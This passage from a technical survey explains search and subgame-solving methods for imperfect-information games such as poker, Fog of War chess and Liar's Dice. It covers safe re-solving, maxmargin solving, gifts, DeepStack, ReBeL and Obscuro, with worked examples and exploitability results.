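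Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used an even simpler method in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In Generals.io, two players simultaneously move armies across a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. The agent trained with PPO and an entropy bonus against its own current policy, without human games or a population of past opponents. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It first practised with the bases close together, because a random policy almost never finds a distant one. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

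Over two months on the game's public ranking, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

The deployed network's parameters are a running average over roughly the last thousand training rounds. After the first few thousand rounds, the averaged network was always stronger than the latest one, by 65 Elo points on average. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains responses to opponents that the latest policy no longer meets. But CFR and fictitious play average strategies rather than parameters, and their theory does not imply that averaging parameters lowers exploitability.

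The 256 games against the strongest human are some evidence of robustness, since a person who plays the same agent that often has a chance to find a weakness. An adversary trained against the fixed network could search for one over millions of games, and it can also reveal differences that matches miss. In 13-card Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý found no difference in win rate between R-NaD with and without the learned model, but the trained adversaries won about twice as much against the version without it.

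## Recomputing part of the game during play without becoming exploitable

A strategy computed before play has to cover every situation that could arise, but only a few of them occur in a match. A program can therefore prepare a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and compute a more detailed one for the situation it reaches. Chess programs search this way on every move, and they can ignore the rest of the game because the best move depends only on the current position. In a game with hidden information, a program that ignores the rest of the game can become much more exploitable than its blueprint.

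### Coin Toss

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to explain the problem. Only the first player sees whether a fair coin lands Heads or Tails. She can then sell the coin or play. Selling gives her 0.5 on average if the coin landed Heads and −0.5 if it landed Tails. If she plays, the second player guesses how the coin landed, and she loses 1 if he is right and wins 1 if he is wrong. He can also forfeit, which gives her 1 and is never a good choice for him.

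Everything after she chooses to play is a subgame, the part of a game that remains after some publicly seen events. It has two starting positions, Heads and Tails, which he cannot tell apart. If he guesses Heads with probability h and Tails with probability t, playing earns her 1 − 2h when the coin is Heads and 1 − 2t when it is Tails. Her best response picks the better of selling and playing in each case, and earns

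½ max(0.5, 1 − 2h) + ½ max(−0.5, 1 − 2t)

He does best with h = 1/4 and t = 3/4. Playing then earns her exactly what selling does, for an average of 0. He cannot hold her below 0, because she can always sell. The value of the game is therefore 0, and the formula also gives his exploitability. (Brown and Sandholm derive these probabilities correctly but swap them later in the paper. Guessing Heads with probability 3/4 would have an exploitability of 0.5.)

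The selling prices are outside the subgame, but they determine how he should play in it. If selling earned −0.5 for Heads and 0.5 for Tails, he should guess Heads with probability 3/4 instead. A method that uses only the subgame would have the same input in both cases, so it could not adjust his strategy to the prices.

### Unsafe solving

Suppose that in the blueprint she plays with probability 3/4 when she has Heads and 1/2 when she has Tails, while he guesses Heads with probability 1/2, guesses Tails with probability 1/4 and forfeits with probability 1/4. Against his strategy, playing earns her 0 with Heads and 0.5 with Tails. Her best response is to sell Heads and play Tails, so the blueprint's exploitability is 0.5.

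Unsafe subgame solving recomputes his strategy assuming she has followed the blueprint so far. The coin is then Heads with probability (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5, so he should always guess Heads. But if she departs from the blueprint, selling every Heads for 0.5 and playing every Tails for a certain win of 1, she averages 0.75. The method is called unsafe because it can raise exploitability, as it does here.

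Recomputing part of the game during play can produce an exploitable strategy even when the blueprint is perfect. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example in which the first player wins 1 if both players choose Heads, 2 if both choose Tails, and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium, both choose Heads with probability 2/3. If the first player assumes that her opponent does so, all her strategies earn 2/3 on average, so a solver may return any of them, including always choosing Heads, which earns 0 if her opponent always chooses Tails.

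### Letting the opponent leave

Burch, Johanson and Bowling introduced a safe method, re-solving, in 2014. It solves an augmented subgame, which a program builds as follows:

1. For each piece of private information the opponent may hold at the start of the subgame, compute what a best response to the blueprint would earn her from there. This is her alternative payoff. In Coin Toss it is 0 for Heads and 0.5 for Tails.
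2. Add a chance move that selects a starting position, with probabilities based on the game's own chance events and the searching player's earlier actions. The opponent's earlier actions are left out, so the program makes no assumption about how she got there.
3. Let the opponent see her private information and choose between entering the subgame and leaving with the alternative payoff.
4. Solve this game, keep the searching player's strategy and discard the opponent's.

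She can always secure the alternative payoffs by leaving. He can hold her to them by playing the blueprint, so a solution never lets her earn more by entering than by leaving, whatever private information she has. Working backward through the full game, none of her earlier actions becomes more valuable either. This gives the safety theorem:

expl(new strategy) ≤ expl(blueprint)

The new strategy follows the solution inside the subgame and the blueprint elsewhere. The argument also applies to a program that re-solves whichever subgame it reaches, since this is equivalent to replacing its strategy in every subgame.

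In Coin Toss, the two conditions are 1 − 2h ≤ 0 and 1 − 2t ≤ 0.5, which simplify to h ≥ 1/2 and t ≥ 1/4. The blueprint meets both, so re-solving may return it unchanged, including its forfeits. Guessing each side half the time also meets them and has an exploitability of only 0.25. Re-solving doesn't distinguish between these solutions because it was originally designed to save memory. A program could store only the values at the start of each subgame and reconstruct a strategy when needed.

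### Margins

Moravčík and colleagues introduced maxmargin solving in 2016 to improve the strategy in the subgame. The margin for a piece of private information is the alternative payoff minus what the opponent can earn by entering the subgame with that information. Re-solving only keeps margins from being negative, while maxmargin makes the smallest one as large as possible. To solve this version with CFR, the program subtracts the alternative payoffs from the payoffs in the subgame and lets the opponent choose which private information to start with, so she picks the one with the smallest margin.

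The margins in Coin Toss are 2h − 1 for Heads and 2t − 1/2 for Tails. If he never forfeits, they are equal at h = 5/8 and t = 3/8, where both are 1/4. Her best response still sells Heads for 0.5, but playing Tails now earns only 0.25, so his exploitability falls to 0.375.

Brown and Sandholm proved that if a best response enters the subgame with some private information, exploitability falls by at least the margin for that information times the probability that chance and the searching player's own actions lead there. Here that bound is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which equals the drop from 0.5 to 0.375.

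### Gifts

Neither method can find the optimal strategy in Coin Toss, because both require h ≥ 1/2. This requirement protects him if she plays with Heads, but doing so is a mistake against the blueprint, because she would get 0 by playing and 0.5 by selling. Brown and Sandholm call the difference a gift. He can let playing with Heads become more valuable to her as long as she still has no reason to do it, so their method, reach subgame solving, adds the gift to her alternative payoff.

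With the gift, the alternative payoff for Heads rises from 0 to 0.5. For Tails it stays at 0.5, because playing was already her better action. Re-solving now allows any h and t of at least 1/4, which includes the optimal strategy but also the blueprint. Maximising the smaller margin gives h = t = 1/2 and an exploitability of 0.25.

Brown and Sandholm introduce reach solving by pointing to the strategy with exploitability 0, but gifts alone do not produce that strategy in this example. The alternative payoff for Tails is still a problem because it comes from a blueprint that gives her too much. With the equilibrium payoffs, 0.5 for Heads and −0.5 for Tails, the optimal strategy is the only solution.

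| Second player's strategy | Guesses Heads | Guesses Tails | She earns by playing Heads | By playing Tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Re-solving, worst solution | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Re-solving, best solution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
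| Maxmargin with gifts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium alternative payoffs | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In every row but the last, her best response is to sell Heads and play Tails. In the last row, selling and playing earn the same.

A program must divide a gift among all the subgames where it could be used. Suppose that after she plays, a public coin flip leads to one of two identical subgames, and he guesses Heads and Tails equally often in both. Playing with Heads earns her 0, so the gift is 0.5. If he changes only one subgame, he can always guess Tails there. She reaches it half the time, so playing with Heads earns her 0.5 on average, the same as selling, and his exploitability falls from 0.25 to 0. But if he also always guesses Tails in the other subgame, playing with Heads earns her 1, and his exploitability returns to 0.25. Raising the alternative payoff by 0.5 in each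 subgame, instead of by 1, keeps the total within the gift.

A gift may also shrink when the program re-solves other parts of the game. If better play after a sale lowered the price of Heads to 0.25, she would give up less by playing. Brown and Sandholm therefore count only alternatives that end the game immediately, such as folding in poker, because later computation cannot change their payoffs. Their method would be safe without this restriction, but it would not guarantee an improvement.

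### Estimated alternative payoffs

The blueprint's weaknesses inflate the alternative payoffs, so a program that relies on those payoffs may settle for a small improvement. Brown and Sandholm got better results by estimating what the opponent would earn if both players played well. A poor strategy can still give good estimates. For one simplified no-limit poker game, they solved an abstraction, a smaller version that merges similar situations. It was 0.02 percent of the full game's size. An opponent could beat the resulting strategy for one of the seats by 112 thousandths of a big blind a hand, but the estimate of the second player's expected winnings was 35 thousandths, close to the true value of 37.

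With estimates, exploitability can rise above the blueprint's, but a different bound applies. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy that the program could reach by changing only its play in the subgames, and let Δ be the largest error in the estimated payoffs against σ*. Maxmargin solving then gives

expl(new strategy) ≤ expl(σ*) + 2Δ

Against σ*, the opponent can exceed her estimated payoff by at most Δ, so every margin of σ* is at least −Δ. Maxmargin finds a strategy whose smallest margin is at least as large as that of σ*. Against that strategy, she therefore earns at most Δ more than the estimate, and the estimate is at most Δ above what she would earn against σ*.

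Treating an estimate as exact can still lead to bad choices. Suppose the opponent's estimated earnings with two hands are 1 and 10. One strategy lowers them to 0.99 and 9.99, while another changes them to 1.01 and 0. The safe methods choose the first because the second has a negative margin, even though the estimate could easily be off by 0.01. Brown and Sandholm instead draw the alternative payoffs at random around the estimates and show the draw only to the opponent, so that small negative margins are penalized only slightly.

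### Results in poker

Brown and Sandholm measured exact exploitability in simplified versions of no-limit hold'em. They computed each blueprint after grouping similar hands into "buckets", then solved subgames without the grouping. The table gives results for their larger game with two betting rounds, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
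|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Maxmargin with shared gifts | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Uncertain estimates with shared gifts | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

With the best blueprint, unsafe solving made the program almost ten times as exploitable. It often did well in other cases. In the smaller two-round game with 30,000 buckets, it lowered exploitability from 9.1 to 0.55, further than any safe method, and in a three-round game it was close to the best. But a program cannot determine in advance whether unsafe solving will raise or lower its exploitability, because measuring exploitability requires computing a best response over the whole game.

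Neither the safety theorem nor the 2Δ bound covers the method that reached 9.8. Brown and Sandholm prove the bound for maxmargin with fixed estimates, but this method uses re-solving with randomly drawn estimates. Treating the estimates as exact gave 30.1 in the same game, which was worse than maxmargin, so most of the improvement came from allowing for their uncertainty.

Dividing the gifts among subgames in the theoretically correct way helped little, because there are 1,755 possible sets of shared cards after the first betting round and in many of the resulting subgames the share goes unused. Multiplying the gifts by 1,755 lowered the result from 9.8 to 8.8, but the total can then exceed the original gift. In a separate test, multiplying them by 100,000 gave a worse result than using no gifts.

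### Choosing among safe solutions

An augmented subgame usually has many solutions. They are equally good in that game, but some can be more exploitable than others in the full game, as the two re-solving rows for Coin Toss show. If the opponent would leave with a certain hand anyway, the program's play against that hand doesn't affect the augmented game's value. A solver may therefore choose a strategy that plays badly against that hand, even though the hand can matter in the full game.

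In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) fix this by making the opponent enter with every hand at least a small fraction of the time, then letting that fraction approach zero. The solver must then play sensibly against all hands, and the result is still a solution of the original augmented subgame, so it remains safe. How often each hand enters determines which solution the method selects. Kubíček and colleagues suggest using the blueprint's frequencies, which unsafe solving treats as certain.

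They tested this on blueprints of varying quality in Leduc Hold'em, Liar's Dice and a small version of Goofspiel. The refinement more than halved exploitability in some cases, and re-solving with blueprint frequencies did about as well as unsafe solving. In Leduc it also beat maxmargin, which earlier researchers had generally considered the better method. The refinement can still favor the wrong solution. In the Coin Toss blueprint, she plays more often with Heads, so the refinement would choose h = 3/4 and t = 1/4. That strategy drops the forfeits, but its exploitability is still 0.5.

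### Nested solving and Libratus

Abstractions for no-limit poker include only a few bet sizes, but an opponent can bet any amount. Programs used to round any other bet to the nearest included size. This works for a bet of $101 when the abstraction contains $100, but not for $150 when the nearest sizes are $100 and $200.

When the opponent makes a bet that isn't in the blueprint, nested subgame solving instead computes a new response by building and solving the subgame that follows. The alternative payoff for each of her hands is an estimate of what she could have earned with the actions already in the blueprint, so the program tries to leave her no better off for choosing the new bet. The solution then becomes part of the blueprint, and the process repeats the next time she makes a bet outside it. Kubicek and colleagues note that safety depends on updating the blueprint this way, because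 each computation must use values that match the strategy the program has been playing.

To test the method, Brown and Sandholm left bets of three quarters of the pot out of one player's abstraction. With the best rounding method, exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than a player would lose by folding every hand. Nested maxmargin solving with gifts reduced it to 119, and unsafe solving reduced it to 148.

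*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how the program Libratus used these methods. Libratus followed a detailed blueprint in the first two betting rounds, usually rounding unfamiliar bets. From the third round on, it solved the remaining subgame without grouping any hands, and solved again after each unfamiliar bet. Because of gifts, it could focus less on hands such as a seven and a two of different suits, which a sensible opponent would have folded at the start. Each night it also computed responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most in the first round, and added them to the blueprint.

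In January 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. Matches against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, roughly indicate how much the search contributed. In the same units, the blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15, while the full program won by 63 ± 28. DeepStack, developed at the same time, used a similar method but estimated values with a neural network instead of solving early subgames to the end.

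### When the subgame is too large

A safe subgame must include everything either player may consider possible, everything each may think the other considers possible, and so on. In two-player Texas Hold'em the players see all actions, so only the private cards are unknown, and these have at most about 1.6 million combinations. In some other games the subgame is much larger. Suppose chance picks a whole number n, and one player learns n/2 rounded down while the other learns (n + 1)/2 rounded down. If n is 4, the first player knows that it is 4 or 5. But if it is 5, the second player thinks it may be 6, in which case the first player would think it may be 7. The chain continues through every number, so the subgame is nearly the whole game.

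In Fog of War chess, a single information set can contain ten million positions, and adding the positions the opponent may consider possible can bring the total to 10¹⁴. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) therefore keeps only the positions that the searching player considers possible, or that are within a few steps of reasoning about what each player considers possible. Her strategy at all other positions stays fixed at the blueprint.

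This method, knowledge-limited subgame solving, is not safe on its own. Zhang and Sandholm's counterexample is a version of matching pennies in which chance first picks a number from 1 to N and shows it only to the first player. The second player wins if the pennies match. Suppose N = 100 and the first player's blueprint chooses heads 52 percent of the time at every number. Its exploitability is only 0.04 if each game is worth 1. When the program searches after seeing a particular number, it holds its strategy at the other 99 fixed. Always choosing tails at this one number brings the overall frequency of heads closer to half, so the search selects tails. But the same search at every other number also selects tails, so the program always loses to an opponent who always chooses tails.

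Zhang and Sandholm restore safety in several ways. The program can write each solution permanently into the blueprint but play it only in later games, or it can search at only some of its information sets, chosen so that their changes cannot add up. If it searches everywhere without these precautions and the blueprint is an equilibrium strategy, no equilibrium strategy of the opponent can exploit the result. This guarantee is weaker because an opponent may still be able to exploit the result by taking a risk herself. In their experiments on medium-sized practical games, unrestricted search always lowered exploitability.

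*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess. Its predecessor, Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program, beat an amateur but lost to the top-rated human. Obscuro needs no blueprint on its first move, and afterwards it uses the strategy saved from its previous search. It combines re-solving and maxmargin.

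Kubicek and colleagues continue training a neural policy on games sampled from the current situation instead of building the subgame. A small temporary network learns when the opponent would leave. In Battleship, a policy with this extra training won over 80 percent of games against one without it. However, their alternative payoffs are estimates of what the opponent gets when both players follow the blueprint, so the safety theorem does not strictly apply.

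They also prove a limit on the damage that training can do without alternative payoffs, if a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the blueprint. For a blueprint with exploitability ε, payoffs of at most b in size and a penalty of weight α, the solution's exploitability is at most

ε + b√(4ε/α)

With ε = 0.01 and b = α = 1, this is 0.21, so the bound allows a large increase even from a good blueprint. The bound also applies only when the program solves the whole game this way, and exploitability can be higher if the program trains in separate subgames.

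### More than two players

The safety theorem relies on the opponent's gain being the searching player's loss. With three players, a change can move value from one opponent to another. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which everyone starts with a payoff of 0 and nobody can gain by switching actions. The searching player then changes to an action that leaves her own payoff the same, lowers the first opponent's by 1 and raises the second's by 1. The first opponent can get back to 0 by switching, so the players are no longer in equilibrium. His margin is still zero because his best reply earns the same 0 as before, and only the second opponent's margin is negative.

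Li and Huang measure safety by the largest amount that any player could gain by switching. They prove that a new subgame strategy raises this gap by at most the sum of four terms:

- what the searching player could have gained in the subgame against the blueprint;
- how far the new strategy falls short of that gain;
- the opponents' negative margins, weighted by how likely each situation is;
- a term for changes in the players' total payoff, which is zero in poker unless the house takes a share of the pot.

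After each search, the program computes a bound of this kind and keeps the blueprint if the bound is too high. Ordinary re-solving raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes in 29 percent of cases in three-player Kuhn poker and 2 percent in three-player Leduc. The check rejected all of these cases while accepting 41 percent of all new strategies in Kuhn and 86 percent in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took about 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the search.

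This safety guarantee is weaker than the one for two-player games. The gap depends on all the players' strategies together, so it can rise because an opponent's blueprint has become a poor reply, even if the searching player's worst case is unchanged. The theorem covers one searching player at a time and requires solving the subgame to its end, which is rarely feasible in large games.

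## Looking ahead a few moves with learned values

Solving a subgame to its end is practical late in a poker hand, but near the start the subgame is too large. Chess programs have the same problem, so they look only a few moves ahead, estimate how good each resulting position is, and choose the move that leads to the best one. In games with hidden information, this method can fail even if every estimate is correct.

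### Why one value per position is not enough

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates the failure with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose Scissors. The first player chooses, and the second then chooses without seeing her move. The table gives the first player's payoffs.

| | He plays Rock | He plays Paper | He plays Scissors |
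|---|---|---|---|
| She played Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| She played Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| She played Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

At equilibrium, both players choose Rock and Paper with probability 0.4 each and Scissors with probability 0.2. The value of the game is 0. A chess-style search for the first player looks one move ahead and assigns each of the three resulting positions its value under equilibrium play. All three values are 0, so the search scores every strategy equally, including always playing Scissors, which loses 2 to an opponent who always plays Rock.

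The three values are correct only if the second player keeps to his equilibrium strategy. If the first player plays Scissors more often, he should play Rock more often. He cannot see her choice, so his best reply depends on the probabilities of all three of her moves. The value of Scissors to her therefore depends on how often she plays Rock and Paper. Similarly, a bet with a strong poker hand is worth more if the player also bets with some weak hands, because the opponent then has a reason to call.

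### Public belief states

A public belief state consists of what everyone has seen, together with the probabilities of each player's private information. In the example, the belief state after the first move is the list of probabilities r, p and s that she chose Rock, Paper or Scissors. If he replies as well as possible to these probabilities, her expected payoff is

V(r, p, s) = min(p − 2s, 2s − r, 2r − 2p)

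where the three terms are her payoffs against Rock, Paper and Scissors. This function is −2 if she always plays Scissors and −1/3 if she plays all three moves equally often. It reaches its maximum of 0 only at her equilibrium strategy. A search that looks one move ahead can therefore find that strategy if it uses V instead of a separate value for each position.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin et al., 2020) explains why such a function exists in general. Suppose each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified game, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces 156 numbers, the probability of each action for every card she might hold, and the referee draws an action from the probabilities for her real card. Everyone can then update the 104 probabilities that describe what the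 two players may hold. If the players know each other's strategies in the original game, the two games are strategically identical. The modified game has no private information, so each of its states has a single value, as a chess position does.

CFR needs a value for each private holding as well as the overall value. In the example with r = p = s = 1/3, the second player's best reply is Rock, so the first player gets 0 with Rock, 1 with Paper and −2 with Scissors. The average is −1/3. Because Paper does better than Scissors, CFR moves probability from Scissors to Paper. This changes the beliefs, so the program has to evaluate the new belief state in the next round.

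The separate values may not be unique. When she plays her equilibrium strategy, all his replies are equally good for him, but each gives a different list of values for her three moves. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) likewise shows that a game can have several suitable value functions.

### One decision by DeepStack

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, applied this idea to two-player no-limit hold'em. DeepStack stores no strategy for the whole game. Between decisions it keeps two lists. One gives the probability that DeepStack would hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far. The other gives a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each of her hands, which serves as the alternative payoff in re-solving. A decision then takes five steps:

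1. DeepStack builds a tree of the possible play from the current situation, usually to the end of the betting round.
2. It adds the option for the opponent to leave with her stored payoff.
3. It runs at least 1,000 rounds of CFR. In each round, the current strategies determine both players' hand probabilities wherever the tree stops. A neural network takes these probabilities, the pot size and the shared cards, and returns a value for every hand of each player.
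4. It averages the strategies from the later rounds, draws an action for the hand it actually holds, and discards the rest of the strategy.
5. It updates its own hand probabilities by Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's stored payoffs with the values computed for the chosen action.

When a shared card appears, DeepStack uses the payoffs it computed for that card and rules out impossible hands. When the opponent acts, DeepStack changes neither list. The stored payoffs reflect what she can earn with her best action, so letting her earn that much after any other action does not raise DeepStack's exploitability. DeepStack therefore doesn't have to estimate her hand from her bets or round an unusual bet to a familiar size.

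At the start of a hand, the depth limit reduces the problem from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a few bet sizes reduces it further to about 10⁷, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues generated and solved ten million random situations with four shared cards, then trained a network on the solutions. They used that network to help solve a million situations with three shared cards and trained a second network on those solutions.

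If the network's values have an error below ε and each decision uses T rounds of CFR, then

expl(DeepStack's strategy) < k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. A more detailed version of the theorem shows how errors build up. After d re-solving steps, the bound is

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε

for constants k and j. Each step adds one error from stopping CFR early and two from the network, one through the stored payoffs and one where the new tree stops. After ten steps the factors are 11 and 21. More rounds of CFR shrink the first term, but only a more accurate network shrinks the second.

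The version of DeepStack that played does not satisfy the theorem. Moravčík and colleagues note that leaving out bet sizes voids the guarantee. They also took the opponent's stored payoffs from her strategy in the solver instead of from a best response. This lowered exploitability in preliminary tests, but it is not backed by a proof. When DeepStack acts first in a betting round, it relies heavily on an estimate of the opponent's likely hands, so it loses the re-solving guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

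The main evidence for the full program comes from matches against 33 professionals. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won an average of 0.486 ± 0.040 big blinds per hand after a correction for luck. Of the eleven players who completed the planned 3,000 hands, it beat ten by a statistically significant margin. An automated attack that won more than 3 big blinds per hand from earlier programs lost to DeepStack, but a stronger attack could still expose a weakness.

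### ReBeL

Most randomly generated poker situations would never occur between good players. DeepStack's designers therefore used their knowledge of poker to choose realistic pot sizes and to group similar hands. ReBeL, by Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, instead learns its values from the situations its own search reaches.

ReBeL starts at the first belief state of the game, builds a tree a few moves deep and solves it with CFR, using its current network for values at the leaves. The average value of each private holding at the root becomes a training example. ReBeL then picks one of the CFR rounds at random, follows that round's strategies to a leaf and repeats the process from there until the game ends. One player sometimes moves at random so that training covers more situations. Picking a random round matters because CFR uses the network in every round, including early ones when the strategies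 are still poor. With an idealised network that stores exactly the latest value for each belief state it has been trained on, the error in the values is at most of order 1/√T.

During a match, ReBeL has no access to the opponent's strategy, so it cannot compute the true belief state. Assuming that she has followed the strategy it computed for her is unsafe. In the rock-paper-scissors game, suppose the solver gives her probabilities of 0.401 for Rock, 0.4 for Paper and 0.199 for Scissors, which are almost exactly right. The second player's best reply is then always Paper, and an opponent who expects this can always play Scissors and win 2.

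ReBeL avoids this by again picking a random CFR round and assuming both players follow that round's strategies. In some rounds its best reply is Rock, in others Paper or Scissors, and the probabilities average out to an approximate equilibrium. Brown and colleagues prove this for a fully trained network, with an error that depends on the network's accuracy and the number of CFR rounds. The guarantee holds only if the opponent doesn't know which round ReBeL picked.

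They measured exploitability, averaged over the two players, in small versions of Liar's Dice. All four methods in the table used 1,024 rounds, and ReBeL searched two moves ahead.

| Method | One five-sided die each | One six-sided die each | Two three-sided dice each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR on the whole game | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ReBeL with CFR | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Fictitious play on the whole game | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
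| ReBeL with fictitious play | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

The figures for ReBeL are upper bounds because Brown and colleagues estimated its average strategy from 1,024 runs. Even so, ReBeL with CFR was probably several times as exploitable as CFR on the whole game, though solving the whole game with CFR becomes impractical as games grow. In a version of no-limit hold'em without betting in the first two rounds, ReBeL did about as well as 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game, while a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

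In full no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of the professionals who had played Libratus, by 165 ± 69 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands. ReBeL's exact exploitability in that game is unknown. The theorem assumes ideal training, and a match against one person provides little evidence about the trained network's worst-case loss.

### One algorithm for chess and poker

In chess, both players know the position, so each public belief state contains a single position with probability 1. A value function over belief states then reduces to an ordinary chess evaluation. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) uses this to build one algorithm that plays chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly hidden opponent.

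Student of Games alternates between improving the strategies in its current search tree with CFR and adding new positions where they seem most relevant, so its search has no fixed depth. This lets it follow a long line of play in chess without expanding every alternative equally far. It trains its networks on the results of finished games and on further searches from situations that came up in earlier searches.

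Like DeepStack, Student of Games re-solves at each decision. Schmid and colleagues point out that ReBeL's guarantee, by contrast, requires the same search algorithm in matches as in training. They prove that Student of Games approaches equilibrium as its computation and the accuracy of its networks increase, and they report low exploitability in games small enough to measure it. In the large games, the evidence comes from matches, where it beat the strongest openly available no-limit hold'em program and the best earlier program for Scotland Yard.

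### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

The network in DeepStack or ReBeL has to handle any combination of beliefs, so it takes a lot of computation to train and run. Brown, Sandholm and Amos keep beliefs out of the value function. Their search models the program as following a blueprint after the search limit, but lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game. The opponent must make the same choice at all positions she cannot tell apart.

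In the rock-paper-scissors game, the second player's continuations are Rock, Paper and Scissors. If the search includes all three, it recovers the full game and finds the equilibrium. If it includes only Rock and Paper, the first player's best strategy appears to be Paper with probability 0.8 and Scissors with probability 0.2, which earns 0.4 against either. This strategy loses 1.6 against Scissors, the missing continuation.

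Brown, Sandholm and Amos prove that the method finds an equilibrium strategy for the searched part of the game if the program is given how well an equilibrium strategy does against every deterministic continuation and what the opponent could have earned by entering the subgame. In practice they offer the opponent at most ten continuations, but the opponent chooses separately at each information set, so ten options at 100 information sets give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. They create the options by making the blueprint fold, call or raise more often, or by repeatedly adding an approximate best response, as in double oracle.

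One experiment measured exploitability in a no-limit version of flop hold'em after a bet that was missing from the blueprint. With one continuation, the search was more exploitable than rounding the bet to a size in the blueprint. Its exploitability with 16 continuations was close to that of a strategy computed with the bet included. Solving to the end of the game would have required a subgame about 10,000 times larger.

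Their program for full no-limit hold'em, Modicum, ran on a four-core processor and needed 700 processor-core hours of preparation, compared with more than a million for DeepStack. Modicum beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 ± 5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while a version with one continuation lost to it by 10 ± 8.

The equilibrium result does not apply to Modicum, because Modicum uses an approximate blueprint and considers only a few continuations. The flop hold'em experiment shows that a few continuations can be enough in that game, but it does not bound Modicum's exploitability. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) later added this kind of search to trained neural policies.

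### When belief states are too large

A network that evaluates belief states needs an input for every possible private holding. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, but a Stratego player's hidden pieces can have more than 10³³ arrangements. At that size, even a strategy for the next few moves is too large to write down. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, try to compress whole policies into short lists of numbers that a search could use instead. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, summaries computed from a network's parameters predicted exploitability slightly less accurately than guessing the average. Summaries learned together with the policies did better, reducing the squared error by 19 percent in Kuhn and 80 percent in Leduc. Both games are far smaller than those that need such summaries.

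### Obscuro

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* estimates that a full public belief state can contain 10¹⁸ positions. Obscuro never builds that state. On each turn, it lists every position consistent with its own observations, usually at most a million, samples a few hundred, and adds these to the tree saved from its previous move. It then removes any position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled that position out.

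Unlike knowledge-limited subgame solving, Obscuro also recomputes its own strategy at information sets other than the current one. It scored 58 percent over 1,000 games against a version that did not do this. One process solves the tree while others keep extending it.

Obscuro's search accounts for hidden information for several moves. At the edge of the search tree, it uses Stockfish, a standard chess program, to evaluate each position as if both players could see the board. This gives each position a single value, the kind that fails in rock-paper-scissors. Zhang and Sandholm suggest letting the players choose among continuations as a possible remedy.

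Obscuro also randomises among at most its three most likely moves, and often doesn't randomise at all. This helped in matches, where it scored 70 percent against a version with fewer restrictions, but it could make Obscuro more predictable to an opponent who studies it.

Given unlimited time on a complete game tree, Obscuro's method of solving and extending the tree would find an exact equilibrium. That guarantee does not apply in a match, because Obscuro removes positions that, as Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge, may affect the right move. The evidence for its strength is its match results: it scored 85 percent over 1,000 games against Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program, won 97 of 100 games against people of varying skill, and beat the top-ranked human 16–4. It ran on ordinary consumer hardware.

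### Look-ahead with a learned model

Obscuro's programmers supplied the rules of chess. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) introduces LAMIR, a program that instead learns a game's rules from sample games and simplifies the game enough to make search feasible.

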